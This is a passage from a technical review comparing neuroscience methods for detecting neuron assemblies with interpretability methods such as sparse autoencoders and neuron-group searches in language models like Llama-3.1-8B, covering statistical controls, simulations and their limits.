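Curved codes also occur for variables that do not repeat. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters already in the current line along a curve that winds through about six dimensions. If the counts lay on a straight segment of limited length, 40 and 45 would be hard to tell apart. Bending the segment through more dimensions separates them while keeping neighboring counts similar.

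Gurnee and colleagues trained a sparse dictionary on the model, and it described this curve with a family of latents, each active over its own range of counts. They compare these latents to place cells, neurons in the rodent hippocampus that each fire in one part of an enclosure. Both descriptions of the curve are accurate, but counting the latents would give many features where the model has one variable. The same could happen in a brain recording, where an algorithm might split a ring of head-direction cells into several assemblies whose borders depend on the algorithm's settings.

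### What small samples leave out

Waydo and colleagues estimate that 0.54% of neurons belong to a given concept's assembly, so a typical session with 42 units would include on average 0.23 of its members. Only 4.1% of pictures made two or more units respond. Neuroscientists have therefore inferred the assemblies for concepts from cells that they mostly observed one at a time. They have not recorded a large part of any such assembly, so they cannot tell from these data whether its members excite each other or whether activating a few would activate the rest. Londei and colleagues recorded only about 3.4 neurons at once, and most of their assemblies were pairs, so a neuron that seemed to switch partners may have belonged to a single larger group.

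The recordings are also biased toward active cells. In the rat hippocampus, a four-wire electrode is close enough to pick up 120 to 140 neurons, but spike sorting usually identifies only one to five of them. A 2014 review by Rey and colleagues describes a neuron that responded to a picture of the Taj Mahal but produced only 1% of the spikes detected on its wire, so less careful sorting would have missed it.

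Testing neurons with few stimuli makes them look more selective than they are. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 of the 20,000 concepts a person knows, and one of 100 randomly chosen pictures activates it. The chance that none of the other 99 pictures activates it is $0.995^{99}$, or 61%, so most such neurons would look like cells for a single concept. Magyar and Collins consider a direct test of the concept-cell idea impossible because it would require an enormous number of stimuli for every cell. This problem is much smaller for researchers who study language models.

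Small samples can also make orthogonal directions appear to overlap. Two directions that are exactly orthogonal across a million neurons will typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{42}$, or 0.15, when measured in a random sample of 42. Someone who saw only those neurons could wrongly conclude that the code uses superposition. Recording the sample perfectly would not remove the overlap, because the neurons that cancel it are outside the sample.

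## Statistical methods for finding assemblies and features

Neuroscientists use algorithms to find assemblies, and interpretability researchers use them to find features. These algorithms will usually return some directions or groups of neurons, whether or not the network is organized that way. Researchers can check an algorithm by working out what it returns on data without such structure, and by testing whether it recovers directions or groups planted in simulated data. Sparse autoencoders have done worse on such tests than the methods for assemblies, partly because the autoencoders' tests are harder.

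### Principal and independent components

A standard method for finding neurons that fire together starts with principal components analysis (PCA). Lopes-dos-Santos, Conde-Ocazionez and colleagues (2011), in *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis*, describe these steps:

1. **Binning.** Divide the recording into short time bins, often 15 to 30 milliseconds long, and count each neuron's spikes in each bin.
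2. **Z-scoring.** Subtract each neuron's average count and divide by its standard deviation, so that busy neurons don't dominate.
3. **Correlation.** Compute the correlation between every pair of neurons, which gives an $N \times N$ matrix for $N$ neurons.
4. **Decomposition.** Split the matrix into $N$ components. Each component is a list of weights, one per neuron, and has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variance it accounts for.
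5. **Threshold.** Keep the components whose eigenvalues are larger than independent neurons would produce.

With unlimited data, independent neurons would give eigenvalues of exactly 1. In a real recording of $T$ bins, chance correlations spread the eigenvalues out, and random matrix theory gives their upper limit:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \left(1 + \sqrt{N/T}\right)^2 .$$

For 100 neurons and 10,000 bins (200 seconds in bins of 20 milliseconds), the limit is 1.21. If ten of the neurons have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$ and all the others are independent, the largest true eigenvalue is $1 + 9\rho$. A correlation of 0.1 gives 1.9, far above the limit. A correlation of 0.02 gives 1.18, which is below the limit, but chance correlations also inflate the eigenvalue of a real group, so the measured value would typically be about 1.25, just enough for detection. With only 2,000 bins, the limit rises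 to 1.50 and the method would miss this group.

Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues tested the threshold on 40 simulated neurons that fired about one spike per bin. They planted up to ten assemblies of four neurons, each active in 0.5% of 8,000 bins. When the members fired at least five spikes in those bins, the number of eigenvalues above the threshold equaled the number of assemblies. With weaker activity, the method found too few assemblies.

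PCA's components can be misleading when assemblies share neurons. In another simulation, neurons 5 to 9 formed one assembly and neurons 8 to 12 formed another. The two assemblies were equally large and equally active, so PCA did not favor either. The strongest component gave positive weights to all eight neurons, and the next gave neurons 5 to 7 and neurons 10 to 12 weights of opposite signs. Neither component matched a single assembly, either in its weights or in its activity over time.

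Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues solved this by clustering the neurons according to their weights. Many later researchers instead use independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for combinations of the significant components whose activity is as statistically independent as possible. An assembly that is rarely active produces a nearly flat signal with a few large peaks, while a mixture of two assemblies looks more like ordinary noise, so ICA can tell a single assembly from a mixture. Like sparse coding, ICA depends on the units being rarely active. Pompili and colleagues used this method to find their candidate assemblies, and chose each assembly's members with an automatic cut-off between large and small weights.

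### Delays and clusters

Counting spikes in short, fixed bins misses neurons that fire in sequence. Russo and Durstewitz (2017), in *Cell assemblies at multiple time scales with arbitrary lag constellations*, treat both the delay between neurons and the bin width as unknown. Their method starts with pairs of neurons. Suppose neurons A and B each fire in 1,000 of 10,000 bins. If they are independent, B should fire exactly two bins after A about 100 times ($1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 / 10{,}000$). A count of 130 would be weak evidence of an assembly, because both neurons may have fired more while the animal was alert.

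A slow change of this kind affects both orders about equally, so Russo and Durstewitz subtract the number of times A followed B from the number of times B followed A. If the counts are 130 and 200, the difference is 70, whereas independent neurons would typically give a difference of about 13. Testing every pair of 100 neurons at 21 possible delays takes about 100,000 tests, and so many tests require a strict criterion. A result counts only if its probability under independence is below about 0.0000005, as it is for a difference of 70.

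The algorithm then treats each significant pair as a single unit, tests it against the other neurons, and continues until it finds no more members. It repeats the search with different bin widths and takes the width with the strongest evidence as the assembly's time scale. Because it begins with pairs, it would miss a group whose coordination appears only in sets of three or more neurons.

Russo and Durstewitz planted five kinds of assembly among 50 simulated neurons, from exact synchrony to shared rises in firing rate. Across these tests, their algorithm wrongly assigned only about 0.5% of neurons to an assembly. Detection got worse when an assembly contributed less than about 4% of the spikes, or when more than about 30% of spikes were attributed to the wrong neuron. In recordings from rats, assemblies mostly had time scales of 15 to 50 milliseconds in the entorhinal cortex and 120 to 700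 milliseconds in the anterior cingulate cortex, so a single bin width would have suited only one of the two regions.

*Scalable and accurate method for neuronal ensemble detection in spiking neural networks* (Herzog, Morales and colleagues, 2021) clusters time bins rather than neurons. The method describes each bin by the set of neurons that fired in it, discards bins with fewer than three active neurons, and uses PCA to reduce the rest to six dimensions. It then groups bins with similar activity into clusters. A neuron is a core member of a cluster if its firing correlates with the cluster's activity more strongly than in 99.9% of 5,000 random shuffles of the cluster's activity times.

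The simulations contained 100 neurons with seven planted ensembles. The method found all seven when the neurons fired at medium or high rates, but it reported nine at low rates. The simulations allowed at most one ensemble to be active in each time bin, and the method makes the same assumption. If two ensembles were often active together, the method could report the bins they shared as a third ensemble.

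They also applied it to 319 cells from a mouse retina during flashes of light and found ten ensembles. Two of them were active only when the light changed, and had 257 and 222 core members. The shuffling destroys every relation between a neuron and a cluster, including their shared response to the light, so it cannot show whether the cells were coordinated beyond that response. See and colleagues tested for such coordination in auditory cortex by mixing spikes from different repetitions of a sound.

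### More features than neurons

PCA and ICA cannot return more components than there are neurons. They return fewer with the eigenvalue threshold, as *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity* notes about its analysis of rodent recordings. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, which stores 100 codewords in 50 neurons, PCA and ICA would find at most 50. Clusters of time bins and groups built from pairs can outnumber the neurons, but clustering allows only one group to be active at a time. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that k-means, a common clustering method, is equivalent to sparse coding with a single active unit.

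A sparse autoencoder can have many more latents than the layer has dimensions, with dozens active at once. But researchers have to choose its dictionary size and sparsity, whereas the eigenvalue threshold estimates the number of assemblies from the data. Both choices affect the result. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that latents tend to become mixtures of correlated features when too few are allowed to be active, and other kinds of mixtures when too many are.

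### Different seeds, different latents

If a sparse autoencoder recovered the network's own features, it should find the same ones from any random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if two latents, one from each autoencoder, were each other's best match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in both the encoder and the decoder. Two random directions in a layer of this size almost never have a cosine that high.

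By this criterion, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Some of these had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent matched to it in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short character strings inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

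Agreement also depends on the autoencoder's type and size. Paulo and Belrose used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero. The older design, with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, gave more consistent results. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of latents between two dictionaries with 3,072 latents each, though this comparison used only the decoder directions.

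One defense is that the unstable latents matter little. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again comparing only decoder directions. A latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average, but most latents reappeared either almost every time or almost never. Removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their being active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned word fragments much more often than descriptions of stable ones (38.9% against 11.3%).

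Unstable latents from different runs also lay in much the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run divides the same information differently. We would expect this for a circular feature such as the days of the week, because a dictionary can cover the circle with short arcs that start anywhere. Sharing a region is weaker evidence than matching directions would be, because the region had an effective size of about 60% of the layer's dimensions. If the explanation is right, researchers should compare groups of latents rather than single ones.

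### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary can split one latent into several narrower ones even when the data contain no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues in which the data formed two clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly built dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two latents. With so many latents, one of them usually lies closer to a given point than the center of that point's cloud does.

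Another failure, called absorption, occurs when one feature implies another. Let the perpendicular unit vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the directions for "begins with S" and for the word "short". When the word appears, both features are active at strength 1, so the activation vector is $w_1 + w_2$. A dictionary with one latent for each feature has to activate both, giving a sparsity penalty of 2. If the direction of the "short" latent is instead $w_1 + w_2$, that latent can reconstruct the vector exactly while the "begins with S" latent stays inactive, and the penalty is only 1. If every latent's direction has length 1, as in the work of Bricken and colleagues, the penalty is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, which is still less than 2. Training can therefore favor a "begins with S" latent that stays inactive on some words that begin with S, such as "short".

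Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B. One latent identified words beginning with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". A latent specific to that word activated instead. Switching off this second latent reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits (raw scores for possible next tokens), while no other latent changed it by more than 0.5. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35%. Those figures depend on hand-set thresholds and come only from tests of first-letter spelling.

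Splitting can also reflect a real distinction in the network, which may represent several kinds of apostrophe differently. Some newer designs reduce absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders, for example, train the first latents in the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the later ones, which favors general features. But this imposes a hierarchy on the latents whether or not the model uses one.

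### A simple encoder misses the best code

Even if the decoder has the correct directions, the encoder may compute the wrong activations. In the background section's example of three directions at 120 degrees, if one or two features are active at strength 1, the activation vector is one of the six corners of a regular hexagon. Each combination of features gives a different corner, so a procedure that searches over combinations always recovers the strengths. The encoder for the first feature has to output 1 at three neighboring corners and 0 at the other three, using a weighted sum plus an offset, followed by a ReLU. But a weighted sum that takes the same value at three points not on a line takes that value everywhere, so an encoder that outputs 1 at the first three corners also outputs 1 at the other three. The encoder can still detect that the first feature is active, but it cannot give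 the right strength in every case.

O'Neill and colleagues proved a general version. When there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together, no encoder of this kind recovers every sparse combination, even if recovery is possible in principle. They call the loss an amortization gap because the encoder uses one fixed calculation instead of a separate search for each input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) therefore describes the autoencoder as an approximation to sparse coding.

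O'Neill and colleagues simulated 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, and found that sparse coding recovered the feature strengths more than 10% better than a sparse autoencoder. They then tried three methods on one layer of GPT-2. Descriptions of the latents predicted their activity best for an autoencoder with an extra layer in its encoder, with a median F1 score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for both the standard autoencoder and sparse coding. Sparse coding probably did no better than the standard autoencoder because the researchers had not tuned it well for this scale.

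Bricken and colleagues limited the encoder to what the model itself could extract. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, since the activations result from many layers of computation. Their latents have better descriptions, but this does not show that they are right, because a latent can be easy to describe even if the model does not use it.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

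High scores for such descriptions do not even show that the network has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models. They scored each latent much as Cunningham and colleagues had, by how well a language model's description predicted its activity. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped.

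Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector. Without this change, a random network assigns similar vectors to different occurrences of the same word, so a latent can respond to a single word and be easy to describe. Most latents in randomized models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas later layers of trained models had latents that responded to a wider range of tokens.

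Heap and colleagues point out that the autoencoder may be correctly describing the simple computation that a random network performs. In that case, the problem is the score, which rewards simple and complex features equally. Other comparisons, including one using Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model and one using a model trained on chess games, have found clear differences between trained and random networks. Among ordinary language models, the gap in description scores was larger for small models.

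In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values. In another, they let each direction move during training but required it to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They tested these dictionaries mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents each.

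The constrained dictionary came close to the fully trained one in explained variance (0.79 against 0.85) and in description scores (0.87 against 0.90). When Korznikov and colleagues used the single best latent to detect a concept such as a text's sentiment, accuracy was 0.69 for the constrained dictionary and 0.72 for the trained one. They also tested editing one fact in a model, such as which country Paris is in, without changing a related one, such as the language spoken there. The constrained dictionary scored 0.73 and the trained one 0.72.

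But the constrained directions were less random than they may seem. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so among 73,728 random directions, the closest to any given feature direction will typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with it. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting point allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which can raise its cosine with the feature to about 0.67. A dictionary that stays "near its random initialization" may therefore have learned a good deal about the features. The version with completely fixed directions is a better control. It did worse, but its explained variance of 0.58 and editing score of 0.57 to 0.62 are still high for random directions.

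Other tests show a clearer difference between trained and random dictionaries. When Korznikov and colleagues used five latents instead of one to detect a concept, the trained dictionaries' advantage grew to between 3% and 8%. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Makelov and colleagues in which a dictionary with fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones at controlling how GPT-2 small picks out the indirect object of a sentence. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

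Human judges can make the same mistake. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people sets of sentences that most strongly activated either one coordinate of the language model BERT or a random direction. People saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences.

### Knockoffs and other controls

Searching thousands of latents for one that matches a concept will turn up some matches by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this problem with the knockoff method from statistics. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable that has the same correlations with the other variables as the original, but contains no additional information about the outcome.

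Enkhbayar took the 512 latents in one layer of Pythia-70M that were most active on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and made a knockoff of each. A classifier was then trained on both the latents and the knockoffs to predict whether a review was positive. For each latent, let $W$ be the absolute value of its weight in the classifier minus the absolute value of its knockoff's weight. If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, $W$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of strongly negative values estimates how many strongly positive values are due to chance. Enkhbayar set the threshold for $W$ so that, by this estimate, at most 10% of the latents that passed did so by chance, and 129 latents passed.

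The guarantee depends on the quality of the knockoff copies. Enkhbayar generated them as if latents followed a bell curve, but real latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also overstates the result by describing the 75% of latents that failed the test as noise or spurious correlations, since many of them may represent something other than sentiment. A latent that passes helps to predict a review's label, but this does not show that the language model uses it.

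These controls each leave a different part of the data or the model intact:

| Control | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue limit (Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues) | All real correlations | The numbers of neurons and bins |
| Shuffled activity times (Herzog and colleagues) | Every link between a neuron and a cluster | How often each is active |
| Reversed order (Russo and Durstewitz) | A preferred order of firing | Slow changes that neurons share |
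| Mixed repetitions (See and colleagues) | Coordination within a repetition | Each neuron's response to the sound |
| Random transformer (Heap and colleagues) | Everything the network learned | The text and the architecture |
| Fixed random dictionary (Korznikov and colleagues) | The learned decoder directions | The language model and a trained encoder |
| Knockoffs (Enkhbayar) | A latent's own information about the label | Correlations among latents |

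Interpretability researchers could make more use of controls that test one specific alternative explanation. For example, two latents may tend to be active a few words apart only because both are common in legal documents. Comparing how often each follows the other, as Russo and Durstewitz do with spikes, would show whether one tends to follow the other for a more specific reason. Correcting for the number of tests is just as useful for latents as for pairs of neurons, but mixing repetitions does not carry over to latents, as explained earlier.

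Neuroscientists, in turn, could borrow the random dictionary. If an assembly's activity distinguishes left turns from right turns, they could check how often random groups of the same number of neurons do too. They could also rerun any algorithm that starts from random values, as ICA usually does, to see whether it finds the same assemblies.

### Neither field has ground truth

Shuffling and randomization show that a result is more than an artifact, but not that it identifies the right assemblies or features. Neither field has a known set of true ones to check against, so the nearest substitute is simulated data in which they are known.

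| Method | What researchers planted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PCA (Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues) | Up to 10 assemblies in 40 neurons | Correct number if activity is strong enough |
| Pairs with delays (Russo and Durstewitz) | Five kinds of assembly in 50 neurons | About 0.5% of neurons wrongly assigned |
| Clustering (Herzog and colleagues) | 7 ensembles in 100 neurons | 7 found, or 9 at low firing rates |
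| Sparse autoencoders (Korznikov and colleagues) | 3,200 features in 100 dimensions | Three of four designs found 7–9% of features when some were much rarer than others |

The autoencoders' test was much harder than the tests for assemblies, which planted fewer groups than neurons. It had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. The compressed sensing formula gives $20 \ln(3{,}200/20) \approx 101$, so 100 dimensions are at the edge of what any method could be expected to decode. Even so, when all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder found 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a close relative, found only three. When some features were far rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK found 43%, and all four designs missed most of the rare ones. They still explained about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that a dictionary has found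 the right features.

Simulations can also expose bad measures. Shi and colleagues describe an audit that tested a standard benchmark on an ideal dictionary, which contained 4,096 of the 16,384 true directions and had exactly correct activations. This dictionary ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries on one measure of how well latents separate concepts.

Board games offer a more natural test because the state of the board is known at every move. Shi and colleagues report that in models trained on board games, dictionaries with 8,192 latents captured the board better than those with 4,096, although the two sizes were indistinguishable on the usual metrics. This test still assumes that the model represents the board in the terms people use. Simulations rest on a similar assumption. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues planted groups of neurons that fire together, and Korznikov and colleagues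 planted independent features along random directions. A method that recovers such units can find them where they exist, but its success is not evidence that a brain or a language model contains them.

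## Searches for neuron groups in language models

Researchers can look for groups among the MLP neurons a model already has, much as neuroscientists look for assemblies among recorded cells. This is more direct than using a sparse autoencoder, which describes a layer through new, learned directions, many of which change from one training run to the next. Several teams searched for neuron groups in 2025 and 2026, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers. In this model, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the residual stream, so it can be positive or negative.

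### Starting from a known task

Many researchers had concluded that neurons make poor building blocks for circuits, the sets of units that carry out particular tasks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, attribute much of this conclusion to what earlier comparisons measured. Those comparisons used the MLP's output, which is its neurons' activations mapped back to the residual stream, where the coordinates are arbitrary. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

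Arora and colleagues mainly tested subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They estimated each neuron's influence on that preference, kept the most influential neurons, and fixed all other MLP neurons at their average activations. About 200 neurons preserved the preference almost perfectly, out of some 460,000 at each token position. Circuits built from the latents of sparse autoencoders were no smaller. But average activations preserve whatever the test sentences have in common, so 200 is roughly the number of neurons needed to tell singular from plural rather than to predict the next word.

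Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method picked out 257 influential neurons, from which they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, for concepts such as Texas and state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the strength of a single neuron from another group switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 similar questions. Because they selected the 23 neurons by hand, the result shows that a circuit can contain interpretable groups, but not that most of its neurons belong to one.

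Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a group of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B reuses across several tasks. To answer a question such as "what month is six months after August?", the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle and could in principle find the answer by rotating half a turn from August.

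To show this, Feucht and colleagues found a small subspace of the residual stream that carries the result and copied its contents from one prompt to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from the months question into an unrelated addition problem made it answer 14 or 114. Transfers in this direction gave the predicted sum, or the sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never produced a month.

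The model combines the two numbers in layer 18, but the circle for the answer appears at the final token only around layers 22 to 25. This is still compatible with the earlier finding by Engels and colleagues that moving a day along its circle changes the answer. If the model uses the circle to identify the day in the question, changing the position on the circle changes the sum.

The addition itself depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. They represent the sum $s$ as points on several circles,

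$$\left(\sin\frac{2\pi s}{T},\ \cos\frac{2\pi s}{T}\right),$$

with periods $T$ such as 2, 5 and 10. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 2 shows whether the sum is even. The neurons form separate clusters, one for each period. A neuron in the period-10 cluster should therefore respond similarly to sums of 4, 14 and 24, whether they come from an addition problem or a question about months. Someone who looked only at the text would find these inputs unrelated and might call the neuron polysemantic.

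Feucht and colleagues also changed the model's answers by moving the sum around the circles, but they had to make the new signal ten times as strong as the original. Later layers may therefore also use other information about the sum.

### Groups found from joint activity

In these studies, the researchers chose the task first. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, started from the activations instead. They recorded the MLP neurons of one layer over many tokens, arranged the activations in a matrix $A$ with one row per neuron and one column per token, and factorized it:

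$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0.$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, written as a list of neuron weights, and $Y$ gives the strength of each feature at each token. The strengths cannot be negative, so features can only be added together, not subtracted. The weights can be negative because neuron activations can be. The method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorization because only the strengths must be nonnegative.

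The method also sets all but the largest weights in each feature to zero. This limits how many neurons belong to a feature, whereas a sparse autoencoder limits how many latents are active at once. Small groups are therefore an assumption of the method rather than a finding. Shafran and colleagues used 100 to 400 features per layer, far fewer than the number of neurons, so their results cannot show whether a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

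Shafran and colleagues tested the features by amplifying one at a time while the model continued the words "I think that". A language model rated how well the text expressed the feature's concept and how fluent it was. The features scored higher than sparse autoencoder latents at every layer tested, and often matched or beat directions learned from labeled examples. The autoencoders included large public ones and small ones that the researchers trained on the same data with the same number of features. For the public autoencoders, they sampled 100 latents at random, many of which may have been narrow and hard to steer with. Each feature's score was its best result over several strengths and both signs, so it measures what a feature can do under favorable settings.

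In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core group of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Shafran and colleagues amplified the core group and each day's own neurons separately and measured how the logits of the seven day names changed.

| Neurons amplified | Effect on that day's name | Effect on the other days' names |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
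| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared core | +4.7 to +6.0 for all seven days | |

The core makes every day's name more likely. The exclusive neurons select one day by making its name more likely and most of the other names less likely. Thursday's exclusive neurons mainly promote "Thursday", while Tuesday's mainly suppress the other days.

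This arrangement resembles a set of overlapping assemblies, but perhaps not the kind found in human memory. Related patterns built from a common parent would have a similar shared core, but the versions of Gastaldi and colleagues' model that built patterns this way did not match the recordings from human neurons.

### A search across ten million prompts

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest search so far for groups of neurons that work together. Without choosing tasks in advance, they ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. The search had four steps.

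1. **Attribution.** For each prompt, they estimated how much every MLP neuron at the final token influenced the model's top prediction $\hat y$. The score is the neuron's activation $h$ times the gradient of the prediction's log probability, $\left|h \cdot \partial \log p(\hat y)/\partial h\right|$. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
2. **Graph.** They connected two neurons if both appeared among these top neurons on the same prompts much more often than chance would predict. Suppose each of two neurons is a top neuron on 10,000 of the ten million prompts. By chance, they would coincide on about 10 prompts, give or take 3. The criterion was eight standard deviations above chance, or about 36 prompts in this example.
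3. **Communities.** An algorithm called Leiden divided the graph into communities, groups of neurons with strong connections to one another. Shilov and colleagues ran it at six resolutions, since a finer resolution gives smaller groups, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that were important for more than a fifth of all prompts.
4. **Causal tests.** On up to ten million new prompts, they switched neurons off by setting them to zero and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved.

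To check the first step, they looked for the addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues had identified. Of the 28 neurons for plain addition, 17 were among the 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18. For questions about weekdays, 14 out of 15 were.

The measure in the last step is the KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities do not change. If the model was certain of the next token, a KL of 0.2 means that the token's probability has fallen to about 82%, and a KL of 0.7 means it has fallen to about 50%. A group passed on a given prompt if it met three conditions in some subset of its layers:

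- Removing the group gave a KL of at least 0.7, so the group was necessary.
- Keeping the group and the always-on neurons, but removing all other MLP neurons in those layers, gave a KL of at most 0.2, so the group was sufficient.
- Removing the group along with those other neurons gave a KL of at least 0.7, so the layers themselves mattered.

"Sufficient" here applies only to the chosen MLP layers, which have to rely on the group while the attention sublayers and all the other MLP layers keep working.

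### Six neurons for "an"

One group contains six neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, that make the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. The intact model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an". Removing it gave a median KL of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. Keeping the group and four always-on neurons, but removing the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, gave a median KL of only 0.053. The group was not necessary for some prompts, such as "to give you an", which the model can complete as a fixed expression.

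Removing all the MLP neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones gave a median KL of 3.15, less than the 4.99 from removing only the group of six neurons. This may be because some of the other neurons raise the probability of words that begin with a consonant, and the group normally outweighs them.

To see how the members work together, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group passed and tested all 64 ways of keeping or removing its six members. They kept all other MLP neurons in those layers off, except the always-on ones.

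| Members kept | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has the largest effect alone, but the group works almost as well without it. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting" because the members make unequal but partly interchangeable contributions to the same result. Removing neurons one at a time can therefore be misleading, since a researcher who tested these six that way would conclude that none of them mattered.

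Not every group is redundant. Seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 help the model copy a name from earlier in the prompt, such as the filename Delta.exe. Removing one of them, in layer 23, raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How much the groups explain

The search found thousands of groups, and at least one passed the tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. The share fell to 8.7% when a single group had to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. When groups were limited to 16 neurons instead of 128, at least one layer was explained on 6.7% of prompts. A prompt counts toward these figures even if only part of the model's computation on it is explained, so the share of computation explained is much less than 10.3%.

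To get a random baseline, Shilov and colleagues did a separate run with one million prompts in which they swapped neurons between groups within each layer, keeping each group's size and how often each neuron appeared the same. The shuffled groups covered 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones. A shuffled group may pass when it happens to include one neuron that is enough by itself, as the layer 14 neuron for "an" nearly is. The difference of about seven percentage points is therefore better evidence for coordinated groups than the full 10%.

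Most groups have narrow functions. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify 5,281 of them, and it assigned 42.3% to common phrases, such as "each other", and 19.5% to suppressing particular words. Grammar groups made up only 2.9% of the total but covered 15.3% of the explained prompts, because rules such as when to use "an" apply often. Groups that promote the vocabulary of a topic, such as football, covered 3.0% of explained prompts. These topic groups might be the nearest counterpart to human concept cells, though the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

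The method has limits that could hide other groups. It examines only the final token of each prompt, so it misses groups that span several positions. At each resolution, Leiden puts every neuron in only one group. If the model used codes like those in the toy network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, where each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords, Leiden would have to split most of the codewords. Pooling the six resolutions allows some overlap and raised coverage from 5.7% for the best single resolution to 10.3%.

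### How closely the groups resemble assemblies

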